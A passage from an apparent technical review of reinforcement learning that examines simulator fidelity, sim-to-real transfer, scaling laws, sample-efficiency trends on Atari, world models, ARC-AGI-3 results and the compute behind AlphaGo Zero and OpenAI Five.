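Truong and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that kinematic simulation runs faster. In a longer comparison with the A1 in Habitat, the kinematic policy trained for 500 million steps in three days, while the dynamic one trained for 50 million in seven. The kinematic policy's success rate was 12 percentage points higher, even when tested with full physics.

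The other explanation is that the dynamic policies learned the quirks of their simulator. The A1's dynamic policy, trained in Habitat, succeeded 49.8% of the time in Habitat and 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine. On the real Spot, the dynamic policies commanded low speeds. The authors think this is because fast walking was unstable in the simulator, though it isn't on the real robot.

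These comparisons don't separate the effects of practice and physics, because the dynamic policies had both less practice and different physics. Comparing the policies after 50 million steps each would isolate the physics. Neither explanation seems complete, however. Both policies were reportedly trained to convergence, so more of the same practice should have helped little. The dynamic policies from iGibson also did much better on the real robot than in their own simulator, where they succeeded only 20% of the time, whereas overfitting to a simulator normally makes a policy do worse on the real robot. A third possible cause is the simulated walking controller, which followed commands poorly on some of the robots and is probably worse than Spot's own controller.

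Calling the kinematic simulator "low fidelity" is also slightly misleading. For a policy that acts once a second, the simulator only has to predict where the robot will be a second later. Spot follows its commands roughly, so a simple calculation may predict this better than 240 steps of imperfect leg physics. Truong and colleagues improved the prediction further by taking 6,000 measurements of the difference between Spot's commanded and actual speeds, then adding random errors of that size to the kinematic simulator. This extra fidelity required almost no extra computation and raised path efficiency on the real robot from 83% to 88–89%.

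The result depends on already having a good walking controller. ANYmal's policy, which sets the joint positions directly, could learn nothing from a simulator that doesn't model legs. According to the paper, the same is true of dexterous manipulation, and such tasks will probably need accurate physics. The paper's real-world evidence comes from only one robot in one lobby.

### When simulated scores predict real ones

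Researchers also use simulators to decide which of several methods is best. If the ranking in simulation is wrong, a field can spend years on improvements that exist only in the simulator. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) measured this risk for a small wheeled robot. They set up cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room, scanned the room into the Habitat simulator, and ran nine navigation policies on the same routes in both places. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, and the 405 simulated runs took less than a minute.

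With the settings from a 2019 public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates across the nine policies was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. For path efficiency the correlation was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies changed order between simulation and reality.

One cause was that robots in Habitat slid along walls they hit, as characters in video games do. The policies learned to take shortcuts by pushing into walls, which fails on a real robot that stops on contact. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise. The best, which had neither, raised the correlation to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for path efficiency, with five pairs of policies ranked differently in simulation and on the real robot. The researchers chose these settings using the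 same nine policies and the same room, so the correlations would probably be lower in a new test.

The simulator that ranks policies best may not be the best one to train in. Among the policies that used colour images, the one trained with sliding had a path efficiency of 0.61 in the real world, while the two trained without it had 0.33 and 0.44. Among the policies that used a depth camera, the best was trained without sliding. Motor noise also differed between these policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding.

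Studies of robots that handle objects have found similar problems. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between performance on a standard simulated benchmark and real performance. The correlation rose to 0.895 when the simulation closely copied the real set-up. In *HANDFUL* (2026), nine grasping policies for a robot hand all scored high in simulation but varied widely on the real hand. *ArtVIP* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99, but only across five stages of training on a single task. This is an easier test than ranking different methods, because a policy that improves with training will usually score higher in both simulation and reality.

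### Contact and manipulation

The evidence that fidelity matters is stronger for grasping and assembly, which depend on friction, slipping and small delays in the motors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers compared several physics models with less than four minutes of real data. Eight of ten policies trained with the best-matching model could perform a real grasp, but none of those trained with the worst-matching model could. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) lists an assembly task that succeeded on the real robot half the time when the training had modelled the timing of the motors, and never when it had not.

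The largest of these studies, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), found a smaller effect. Jin, Zhu and colleagues ran more than 10,000 real trials of tasks such as ringing a bell and stacking bowls. They set gravity, friction and bounciness to extreme values in the simulator, and separately varied how realistic the images looked. More realistic physics and more realistic images both improved success in the real trials, but physics helped less, and the benefit of better images levelled off at a medium setting.

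Jin and colleagues trained the policies in this test to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations of each task. Imitation doesn't reward a policy for exploiting the simulator's errors, so the test may understate how much wrong physics harms reinforcement learning. The effect of wrong physics also depends on the task. *High-Fidelity Simulated Data Generation for Real-World Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation Learning* (2025) also used imitation, but implausible physics cut real-world success at wiping a surface from 85% to 51%. Wiping requires steady contact, while a robot can ring a bell by moving its hand to the right place.

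Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed only the amount of training in simulation. They started with a policy trained by imitation, which succeeded in 5.6% of real trials on average. Further training by reinforcement learning in the same simulator raised its real success rate to 33.4%, and training with randomized scenes raised it to 42.8%. The simulator was therefore useful for these tasks even though it was imperfect.

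Another approach is to keep the policy within the range of situations where the simulator is accurate. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) trained a robotic fish with a crude model of water in which a large, slow tail stroke was indistinguishable from a small, fast flutter. An unrestricted policy chose the flutter, which the real motor cannot reproduce. The paper limited the strokes the policy could command, and the restricted policy worked on the real fish. The unrestricted policy was never tested on the real fish, so the size of the benefit is unknown. *ConCent* (2026) applies a similar idea to inserting parts. It uses one real demonstration to identify which contacts matter, models those carefully, and keeps the policy close to them. Both methods fit the finer version of the simulation lemma, in which a simulator error matters only to the extent that the policy encounters it.

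### Paying for speed with fidelity

Some detailed simulators are too slow for reinforcement learning to be practical. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) reports that BeamNG, a detailed driving simulator, runs at about two steps a second. The researchers built a faster approximation of BeamNG's vehicle dynamics that ran at about 6,000 steps a second. It produced 150 million steps in seven hours, which would have taken BeamNG more than two years. Training directly in BeamNG failed within a comparable budget, although that attempt used a different learning algorithm.

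A faster simulator also saves time whenever researchers have to retrain a policy. In *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026), a neural network replaced a detailed simulator of a tracked vehicle and ran at about 16,300 times real time across all its parallel copies. Training took about ten minutes. Researchers rarely get the reward and settings right the first time, and they have to train again after each correction, so the total time is that of one run multiplied by the number of attempts. Comparisons of finished policies, such as that of Truong and colleagues, don't measure this benefit.

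Simplifying the simulator does not always cut training time by a large factor. In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), a simpler model of flight only halved the training time for a hovering task, with about the same accuracy.

### More copies of the same simulator

Faster simulation is useful only if the learning algorithm can use the extra samples. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm. They used Kinetix, a simulator that generates endless small puzzles in two-dimensional physics. With the usual 2,048 parallel copies of the simulator, the policy stopped improving before ten billion steps and then got worse. With more than a million copies on 128 GPUs, it kept improving up to a trillion steps.

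Training with few copies of the simulator can stall because a small batch of samples gives only a rough idea of which changes would help, so the updates are noisy. That rough idea is enough early in training, but later the policy jumps around a good solution without settling on it. Running more copies produces larger batches and steadier updates. Beukman and colleagues tested this explanation on a simulated walking task by limiting how far each update could move a stalled policy, which immediately began to improve again. The policy had needed to make better use of its samples, and running more copies is one way to do that. All their tests used tasks with frequent rewards, so the result may not hold where rewards are rare.

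*Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found another reason that adding copies can help less than it should. If thousands of simulated robots start an episode together, they all go through the same part of the task at the same time, and their samples are too similar. With staggered starts, training time kept falling beyond 6,000 copies, whereas the gains for ordinary PPO faded. The limit of about 4,000 robots that Rudin and colleagues found may therefore have been partly due to their algorithm.

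These results make it hard to divide the credit for progress between simulation and algorithms. An algorithm that stops improving after ten billion samples gains almost nothing from an extra trillion, and one that keeps improving is of little use to someone who can't generate enough samples.

### Buying strength at Hex

A board game's simulator is exact, so experiments can vary the compute without doubts about fidelity. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by self-play and searches through possible future moves before choosing one. The search must be able to query the simulator from any position. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single neuron to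 eight layers of 1,024 neurons.

Jones measured strength in Elo, the chess rating system, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. The best achievable rating rose by about 500 points with each tenfold increase in compute, until play was perfect. A player trained with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board needed about 118,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. Curves fitted to results from small boards predicted the results on larger ones. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros later found a similar relation between compute and strength in Connect Four and Pentago.

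In Jones's experiments, most of the extra compute for larger boards seems to have gone into larger networks rather than more practice. From the smallest board to the largest, he raised the limit on compute 100,000-fold but the limit on samples only fivefold, from 400 million to two billion. He set these limits after preliminary runs, and they aren't measured minimums. Training can also replace some of the search during play. Ten times more training compute cut the search needed during a game by a factor of about 15.

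When the rules, reward and algorithm are fixed, adding compute alone increases playing strength at a predictable rate. Every run used AlphaZero, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a better algorithm would have contributed.

### Predicting larger runs in two video games

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues looked for similar rules in single-player games. They used StarPilot, the shooting game that Hilton and colleagues had studied, and Craftax, a survival game with dungeons. To avoid the problem of uneven scores, they adapted Elo to compare agents that never play each other. Two agents play the same 1,024 levels, and whichever scores higher on a level wins it. They fitted their laws to runs of up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, then made runs 10 and 100 times larger.

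At ten times the compute, the predicted ratings were within about 45 points of the actual ones. At a hundred times, they were about 80 points too high in both games, which changes the expected win rate by about 11 percentage points. In Craftax, the law implied a gain of 224 points from the last tenfold increase in compute, but the agents gained only about 100. This one result doesn't establish that returns are diminishing, but it is a reason not to extrapolate the law much further.

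The laws can also be used to decide how to divide compute between a larger network and more samples. With ten times more compute, it was best to make the network about 2.7 times larger and train it on about 3.7 times as many samples. Zheng and colleagues counted only the network's operations and left out the compute needed to run the games. If the simulator were slow, a larger network would be better under Hilton and colleagues' compute formula.

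Using these laws, Zheng and colleagues set a new record of 54.0% on Craftax, up from the previous best published result of 20.6%. They used A2C, an algorithm from 2016, and trained their agent on 135 billion samples, compared with four billion for the earlier agent. Much of the improvement probably came from training on 34 times as many samples rather than from a better method, but the exact share is unclear because the network size and training settings also changed.

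The trend in Craftax was uneven at small scales. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at 3×10¹⁴, and beat it again at 10¹⁵. In between, the agents discovered that entering the dungeon earned more reward than fighting the monsters outside, and stopped fighting. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a network needs no extra capacity to replace one skill with another, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more samples for the same compute. They call this a conjecture, though records of the agents' achievements during training support it.

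Zheng and colleagues argue against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary environments. How performance grows depends on how a game's rewards interact with the algorithm, so a law fitted to one task can't simply be applied to another. Fitting a new one takes a great deal of simulation. Just to find good settings, they searched nearly 1,400 combinations of compute budget, network size, learning rate and batch size in each game, which would be infeasible on a real robot.

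## Trends in how much experience agents need

Zheng and colleagues' record on Craftax was probably due in large part to extra samples, so a rising record is weak evidence of better algorithms. The number of samples an agent needs to reach a fixed score is a better measure of algorithmic progress. Dorner (2021) tracked this number across several years of publications in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*.

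### Five years of Atari records

Dorner took his data from training curves, which plot an agent's score against the number of samples it has used. For each curve, he recorded how many samples the agent needed to first reach a chosen score. These counts are easy to interpret, since an agent that needs twice as many samples is half as sample-efficient. Comparing scores after a fixed number of samples would be harder to interpret, because twice the score may not mean twice the skill.

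He covered 57 Atari games and simulated robot tasks in which the agent receives either the robot's exact state or only images. At each paper's publication date, he recorded the best sample efficiency so far, even if that paper hadn't improved on it. He then fitted an exponential curve to these records, so long periods without progress slow the estimated trend.

To compare scores between Atari games, researchers convert them to a human-normalized score:

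$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

Random play scores 0%, and professional game testers who had practised each game for about two hours score 100%. Dorner used the median over the 57 games because a few very high scores can dominate the mean. The testers' scores are a modest standard, since the median human world record is 4,400%.

In about five years, the amount of data in the largest Atari projects rose 450-fold, from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion. That is a doubling every seven months. At the normal speed of 60 frames a second, it is an increase from 38.6 days of play per game to 47.6 years. (Dorner's paper gives the first figure as 38.6 hours, but 200 million frames last 38.6 days, and only that value fits a 450-fold rise.)

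Training nevertheless took less time. In 2015, DQN, the first of these systems, took 9.5 days to process 200 million frames. In 2019, MuZero processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours, 1,900 times as many per second. A single copy of the Atari emulator can produce more than 6,000 frames a second, and MuZero's developers used tens of TPUs, chips built for neural networks, to keep up with the frames from many copies.

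Dorner then compared two trends in the best median score. The score doubled every 12 months with no limit on data, and every 23 months among agents limited to 200 million frames. Over five years, these rates multiply the score by 32 and by about 6. He attributes roughly half of the progress to more samples, meaning half of the growth rate. Over the five years, the extra data therefore accounts for a factor of about 5, and everything else for the factor of about 6.

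This split is rough, partly because the unrestricted trend rests on few results. The other half includes more computation as well as better algorithms, because researchers used larger networks and trained repeatedly on the same samples. The two halves also depend on each other, since DQN's training curve gives little reason to think that billions of frames would have helped it.

### Fewer samples for the same score

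The number of frames an agent needed to match DQN's median score halved every 11 months. Dorner repeated the calculation using the scores of three later algorithms as targets and got doubling times of 10, 15 and 18 months for sample efficiency. The 18-month estimate is the least reliable because the record for that target changed only once in three years.

With sample efficiency doubling every 11 months, the samples required for a given score fall about 44-fold in five years. Over a similar period, the largest projects increased their use of samples 450-fold. Researchers were using far more data to reach higher scores rather than using the efficiency gains to save data.

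Dorner found almost no progress on Atari in 2016, then a burst in 2017 after researchers began training agents to predict the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. The best sample efficiency he could measure on the 57-game benchmark was from 2018. He may have missed a later improvement because he had no training curve for MuZero, which reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames.

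Sample efficiency improved faster on the simulated robots, doubling every 11 months on average when the agent received the robot's exact state and every 5 months when it saw only images. Dorner considers the 5-month figure less robust because the image-based tasks had existed only since 2018.

Most of the gains came from off-policy algorithms, which can learn from samples that an earlier version of the policy collected. They store these samples and train on them many times. The algorithm that trained ANYmal instead collected a fresh batch for every update.

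### How far to trust the trend

Tuning is the hardest problem for Dorner's estimates. Researchers made Rainbow, the 2017 agent, more than ten times as sample-efficient when data was scarce by updating it more often and leaving the algorithm largely unchanged. Earlier researchers hadn't needed to do this because they usually wanted the highest final score and could generate frames easily. If researchers paid more attention to sample efficiency over time, part of the trend reflects a change in goals. Dorner thinks this probably happened, but he couldn't correct for it because he relied on published curves. Gains from tuning also tend to run out, and settings that work well for one task may not work for another.

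His choice of tasks may also exaggerate progress, because he picked popular benchmarks and researchers probably prefer benchmarks where progress continues. Researchers gave real robots much less attention. The most cited of three real-robot benchmarks had 31 citations, and only one of the citing papers reported a result on it. The trend therefore comes entirely from tasks with good simulators, where saving samples matters least.

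The counts also leave out samples that researchers used during development. OpenAI's engineers repeatedly changed the network during the original training run of their Dota 2 agent. Retraining the agent with the final design took less than a third as long. A team working on real equipment would have to collect samples for the failed versions too, unless it could do that work in simulation.

Dorner warns against extrapolating the curves very far. If the trend on one image-based walking task continued, an agent would reach a moderate score from a single sample within six and a half years. One sample can't contain enough information to teach an agent to walk, so the exponential improvement has to end before then.

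### Two hours of play

Later research offers a partial check. Atari 100k, which Kaiser and colleagues proposed around the time of Dorner's study, allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so this comes to 400,000 frames, or about one hour and 50 minutes of play, per game. The human testers practised for about as long, though they had already spent years learning to recognise objects and use a joystick.

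Many of the strongest agents on this test use a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what follows an action and so is, in effect, a simulator the agent builds for itself. The agent plays the real game for a while, trains the model on what happened, uses the model to improve its policy, and returns to the game to collect more data.

MuZero's model converts the screen into a list of numbers and predicts how that list will change after each possible action, along with the reward and the value of the resulting position. It doesn't need to generate the next screen. MuZero uses these predictions to search ahead, much as AlphaZero uses the real rules of Hex, and trains its policy to choose the moves the search favoured. EfficientZero adapts this method to small amounts of data by also training the model to predict a list that matches the one computed from the real next screen.

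Dreamer instead uses its model to generate imagined sequences that start from recorded situations, and trains the policy on them. The finished policy then acts without searching. Two later agents use diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. DIAMOND generates images of the game, while *JEDI* (2026) works with a compressed version of the screen. Developers of robots and cars use larger video models in a similar way.

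A learned model has errors, and the simulation lemma applies to it as much as to an engineer's simulator. Dorner describes two common precautions. Some agents use the model to generate only short sequences, each starting from a recorded situation, so errors have little time to build up. Others penalise the policy for moving into situations unlike those in the data.

*DyMoDreamer* (2025) lists the following human-normalized scores for agents that don't search when they play:

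| Agent | Year | Mean of 26 games | Median game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 125% | 49% |
| STORM | 2023 | 127% | 58% |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 146% | 37% |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 157% | 71% |

After the same amount of play, all four agents have a better mean score than the human testers, but none has a better median score. DreamerV3's results on two games show why the measures differ. It scores 82 points in Boxing and 1,118 in Alien, according to *NASDAQ* (2026). These scores are 683% and 13% of the human level, respectively, based on the reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). Some papers now report the average of the middle half of the scores, so that games like Boxing don't dominate.

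Agents that search before every move may do better than those that don't. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero V2, one such agent, as the record holder, and compares its own agent only with agents that don't search.

### Does the later work fit the trend?

An agent that reached the human level on the median game within the 400,000 frames of Atari 100k would use one forty-fifth of the 18 million frames that Irpan gave for Rainbow, an improvement of five and a half doublings in sample efficiency. At Dorner's rates of one doubling every 10 to 18 months, that would take between four and a half and eight years, so the trend from 2017 predicts this result between 2022 and 2026.

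DyMoDreamer's median of 71% in September 2025 falls somewhat short of Dorner's trend, but agents that search have probably scored higher. The later results therefore look roughly consistent with the trend, though this is a loose test. Rainbow's figure is a median over 57 games and the later ones are medians over 26, so the middle game may differ in difficulty. Reported scores for the same agent also vary. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reran STORM with STORM's official code and settings and got 114%, compared with the 127% in the table.

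If the tenfold gain from tuning Rainbow also applied at the human level, tuning would account for more than three of the five and a half doublings. *NASDAQ* includes an enhanced version of Rainbow trained on the same 100,000 interactions as DreamerV3. It outscored DreamerV3 in Breakout (14 points to 10) and Amidar (223 to 97), but scored much lower in Boxing (28 to 82). World models have clearly helped in some games, but they don't account for all of the fall in samples since 2017.

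A world model also doesn't guarantee that an agent will use little data. MuZero had one and still trained on 20 billion frames, because its developers wanted the highest possible score.

### Paying with computation instead of samples

The tenfold gain from tuning Rainbow required more computation. In one version that Dorner cites, the agent did 32 times as much computation per sample, passing each recorded step through the network many more times before collecting the next one.

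World models spend an even larger share of training time on learning, because each imagined step also takes computation. *Mixture-of-World Models* reports about three and a half hours of training per game on a machine with consumer graphics cards, for 400,000 frames, or less than two hours of play. One copy of the emulator running at 6,000 frames a second could produce those frames in about 67 seconds, so nearly all of the training time goes to learning from the data rather than generating it.

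Using more computation to learn from fewer frames isn't worthwhile for anyone who only wants a good Atari player, because generating extra frames takes very little computation. It is useful when the environment can't run faster than real time. At normal speed, Rainbow's 18 million frames would take 83 hours to collect, while the frames allowed by Atari 100k would take under two hours, plus a few hours of computation.

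Agents can also learn from less experience without a world model. BBF, a strong example, uses a larger network and frequent updates. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) adds an ensemble of networks to BBF and reports the GPU-hours next to the score. Readers can then see the tradeoff between samples and computation, which scores alone don't show.

Computation can't supply information that the samples don't contain. In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. An agent that moves at random will almost never cross within the Atari 100k budget. DreamerV3 and STORM both scored zero, while people score about 30. If no recording contains a crossing, the model has no example of the reward to learn from, and training on more imagined traffic won't help. The agent on Jiang's grid had much the same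 problem when its simulator omitted the only gate. Some researchers get round this by changing how the agent explores, and DIAMOND scored 33.

### Learning an unfamiliar game in a few attempts

All of these agents start each game from scratch. Large language models start with what they learned from vast amounts of text and from other training, and some can now learn a new game within a few attempts. The clearest measurements come from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must work out the controls, the rules and how to win. The foundation tested each game on ten people and kept it only if at least two completed every level the first time they played.

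The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent needs $a$, the level score is, in the form that *VISTA* (2026) takes from the official scoring program,

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

On a level with a human baseline of 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. In official tests an agent has to stop after five times the human baseline, so it can't win by trying everything. Later levels carry more weight, and a level that the agent doesn't finish scores zero. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the easy ones. The final score is the average over all the games.

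The benchmark counts only actions in the game, so an agent can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. It therefore measures how many samples an agent uses, but not how much computation.

When the test was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model named in its title scored 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. These scores are for the 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation does not publish.

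All four models worked under similar conditions and could carry forward only the notes they wrote for themselves. The harness, which is the software around a model, makes a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that allows both, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 62.7% is the fairer figure for the trend since March, because the earlier models didn't have this help.

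The 99.9% is still evidence of how much experience the agent needs, since the harness doesn't give it extra moves. In one of these runs, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected that even models able to solve the games would need much more exploration than people.

Astra also substituted computation for samples. On the standard harness, increasing its reasoning effort from "low" to "max" raised its score from 17.5% to 62.7% and cut the total cost from about $38,000 to $26,000. With no reasoning, it scored 35.2%, higher than at low effort. The highest-scoring run cost about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

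One way to use that computation is to write a simulator. The agents in *Schema* (2026) infer the rules of an unknown game and express them as a program. Astra did something similar when ARC Prize let it run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs to find routes and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against the real game. Once such a program is accurate, the agent can test plans in it without taking actions in the real game. MuZero's world model uses the same idea, but these agents can need only a few observations because they have already learned how mazes and patrols usually work.

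### Whether pretraining only moves the cost

ARC-AGI-3 results can't extend Dorner's trend, because the benchmark counts only the actions an agent takes in a new game, while Dorner counts every sample since the start of training. A comparable count for Astra would also have to include the practice that gave it the ability to learn quickly.

Some of that practice may have been on very similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent and solve puzzles like those in the foundation's two earlier benchmarks, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of repetitions, the model would have little left to work out during the test. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. While solving one of the older puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own code for colours, although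 the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

A developer could also build imitations of the new games, and each would be a fast simulator with a clear goal. The foundation tries to keep systems prepared this way off its official ranking, but it can't see everything that went into a commercial model. The choice of games gives better protection, because the hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones, and each must be unlike existing video games and the rest of the set. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain much of Astra's score, though practice at the general skill of working out small games could.

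Researchers also disagree about what the benchmark measures. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes results mainly to how well a model perceives the grid, and much less to planning. If so, part of the rise in scores since March comes from models reading the screen better, much as agents in StarPilot spent part of their training learning to interpret images. The foundation had argued that perception wasn't the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% on one game with a hand-built strategy, but the same strategy scored zero on another game. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports further objections, including that Astra's records depend on heavily optimized prompts.

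Even if pretraining only moves practice to an earlier stage, it can greatly reduce the total amount needed. Suppose a model needs a billion steps of general practice and then 500 steps for each new game. That is far more than the 100,000 interactions of Atari 100k if the model learns only one game, but it averages 1,500 steps per game over a million games. The general practice can also take place wherever experience is easiest to collect, so a task with no simulator of its own could benefit from simulators built for other tasks.

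How much an agent benefits from earlier training depends on how much the tasks have in common. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models work well only in subjects they know enough about and where answers could be checked exactly during training. Grid games have much in common with other games, and with the code and puzzles that models have trained on.

The games are also deterministic, so an agent can often learn what a button does by pressing it once. Many real processes are noisy, and prior knowledge doesn't remove the noise. Distinguishing a method that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 55% of the time takes about 1,600 trials of each by the usual statistical standards. A well-trained model might guess the better method from its training, but otherwise it has to run the trials.

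## The record in games, where the simulator is exact

In a board game, the same program applies the rules in training and in the match, so both error terms in the simulation lemma are zero. If deep reinforcement learning mostly needs accurate practice that is easy to generate, it should do best in games. But the opponent is also part of the environment, and in training the opponent is usually a copy of the policy, which may play quite differently from a person.

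### Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, started with random moves and had no human games to learn from. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a loop in which the program searches for each move, plays it, and trains a neural network on the finished games.

The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its first estimates are poor, so the program looks ahead before it moves. In each simulation, it follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has tried least. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the average for every move along the line. After 1,600 simulations, the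 program chooses a move according to how often the search tried it.

At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game (+1 or −1), $v$ is the network's prediction of it, $p_a$ is the probability the network gave to move $a$, and $\pi_a$ is the share the search gave to that move. The last term keeps the weights small. The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone, so training the network to match the search improves its move probabilities. The next search starts from these improved probabilities and finds even better moves.

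The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it won a match against that program 100–0. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and reached a rating of 5,185 Elo. The same network playing without search was rated 3,055.

Those game counts leave out most of the program's use of the simulator. To look ahead, the program has to compute the board after a possible move, then go back and try another. Its search applies the rules about 1,600 times for every move actually played. At a typical 150 moves per game, the three-day run contained some 735 million played moves and more than a trillion simulated ones.

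AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move and played 44 million games of chess in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours, and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network.

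Generating the games took so many chips because each move in Go required about 0.2 seconds of search. At 150 moves per game, 21 million games add up to 630 million seconds of search, or 35 hours on 5,000 chips, which is almost exactly the reported training time. Most of that time probably went into running the network, since the rules of Go are simple to apply. Generating good play can therefore take a great deal of computation even when the exact simulator takes almost none.

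Earlier programs had the same rules as AlphaZero, so the rules can't explain why it succeeded where they had not. Silver and colleagues mention one, NeuroChess, that also learned with a neural network and won 13% of its games against GnuChess. Faster chips explain part of the difference, but the learning method mattered too. The AlphaGo Zero team trained four network designs with the same simulator and the same fixed set of self-play games. Changing the type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and combining the move and value predictions in one network added about another 600.

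### Dota 2

Dota 2 has a much slower simulator. Two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight over a map for about 45 minutes, and each side sees only the area near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which controlled each hero with a copy of the same network. The network chose an action 7.5 times per second of play, or around 20,000 times a game.

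The team trained the policy with PPO, a common algorithm that Beukman and colleagues later ran on a million copies of a simulator. The policy played 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. It received rewards for winning and for intermediate progress such as collecting resources.

OpenAI (2019) put the total experience at about 45,000 years of play, an average of 250 years a day over 180 days of training. That is roughly ten trillion decisions for each hero. At its largest, the system used 1,536 GPUs to update the network, another 1,440 to choose actions, and 172,800 processor cores to run the game. The engineers slowed each game to about half its normal speed because the machines could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. If each core ran one game, the system would produce 237 years of play a day, so running games in parallel accounts for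 essentially all of the 250.

A game could take up to two hours, so waiting for the result would have delayed learning. Early in the project, the machines sent only complete games, and by then the data was several hours and thousands of updates old. Updates based on it were often useless or harmful. The final system sent data after every 34 seconds of play and relied on the network's estimate of what would follow. This worked because the network could learn to evaluate an unfinished game, and because intermediate rewards let it learn before the game ended.

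Running the game engine took about 30% of the money spent on training OpenAI Five, choosing actions another 30%, updating the network 30%, and other machines the remaining 10%. The network was therefore about as expensive to run as its environment, which fits Hilton and colleagues' rule that a policy shouldn't be much cheaper than its simulator. OpenAI Five read about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game directly from the engine. Training would have cost many times more if the agent had needed to see the screen.

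In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OG, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting as wins the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. The agent had lost to professionals in 2018, and OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times more training compute. OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms for planning over long periods, but found that it mainly needed scale. This is some of the best evidence from games that more simulated practice can be enough, without a new kind of algorithm.

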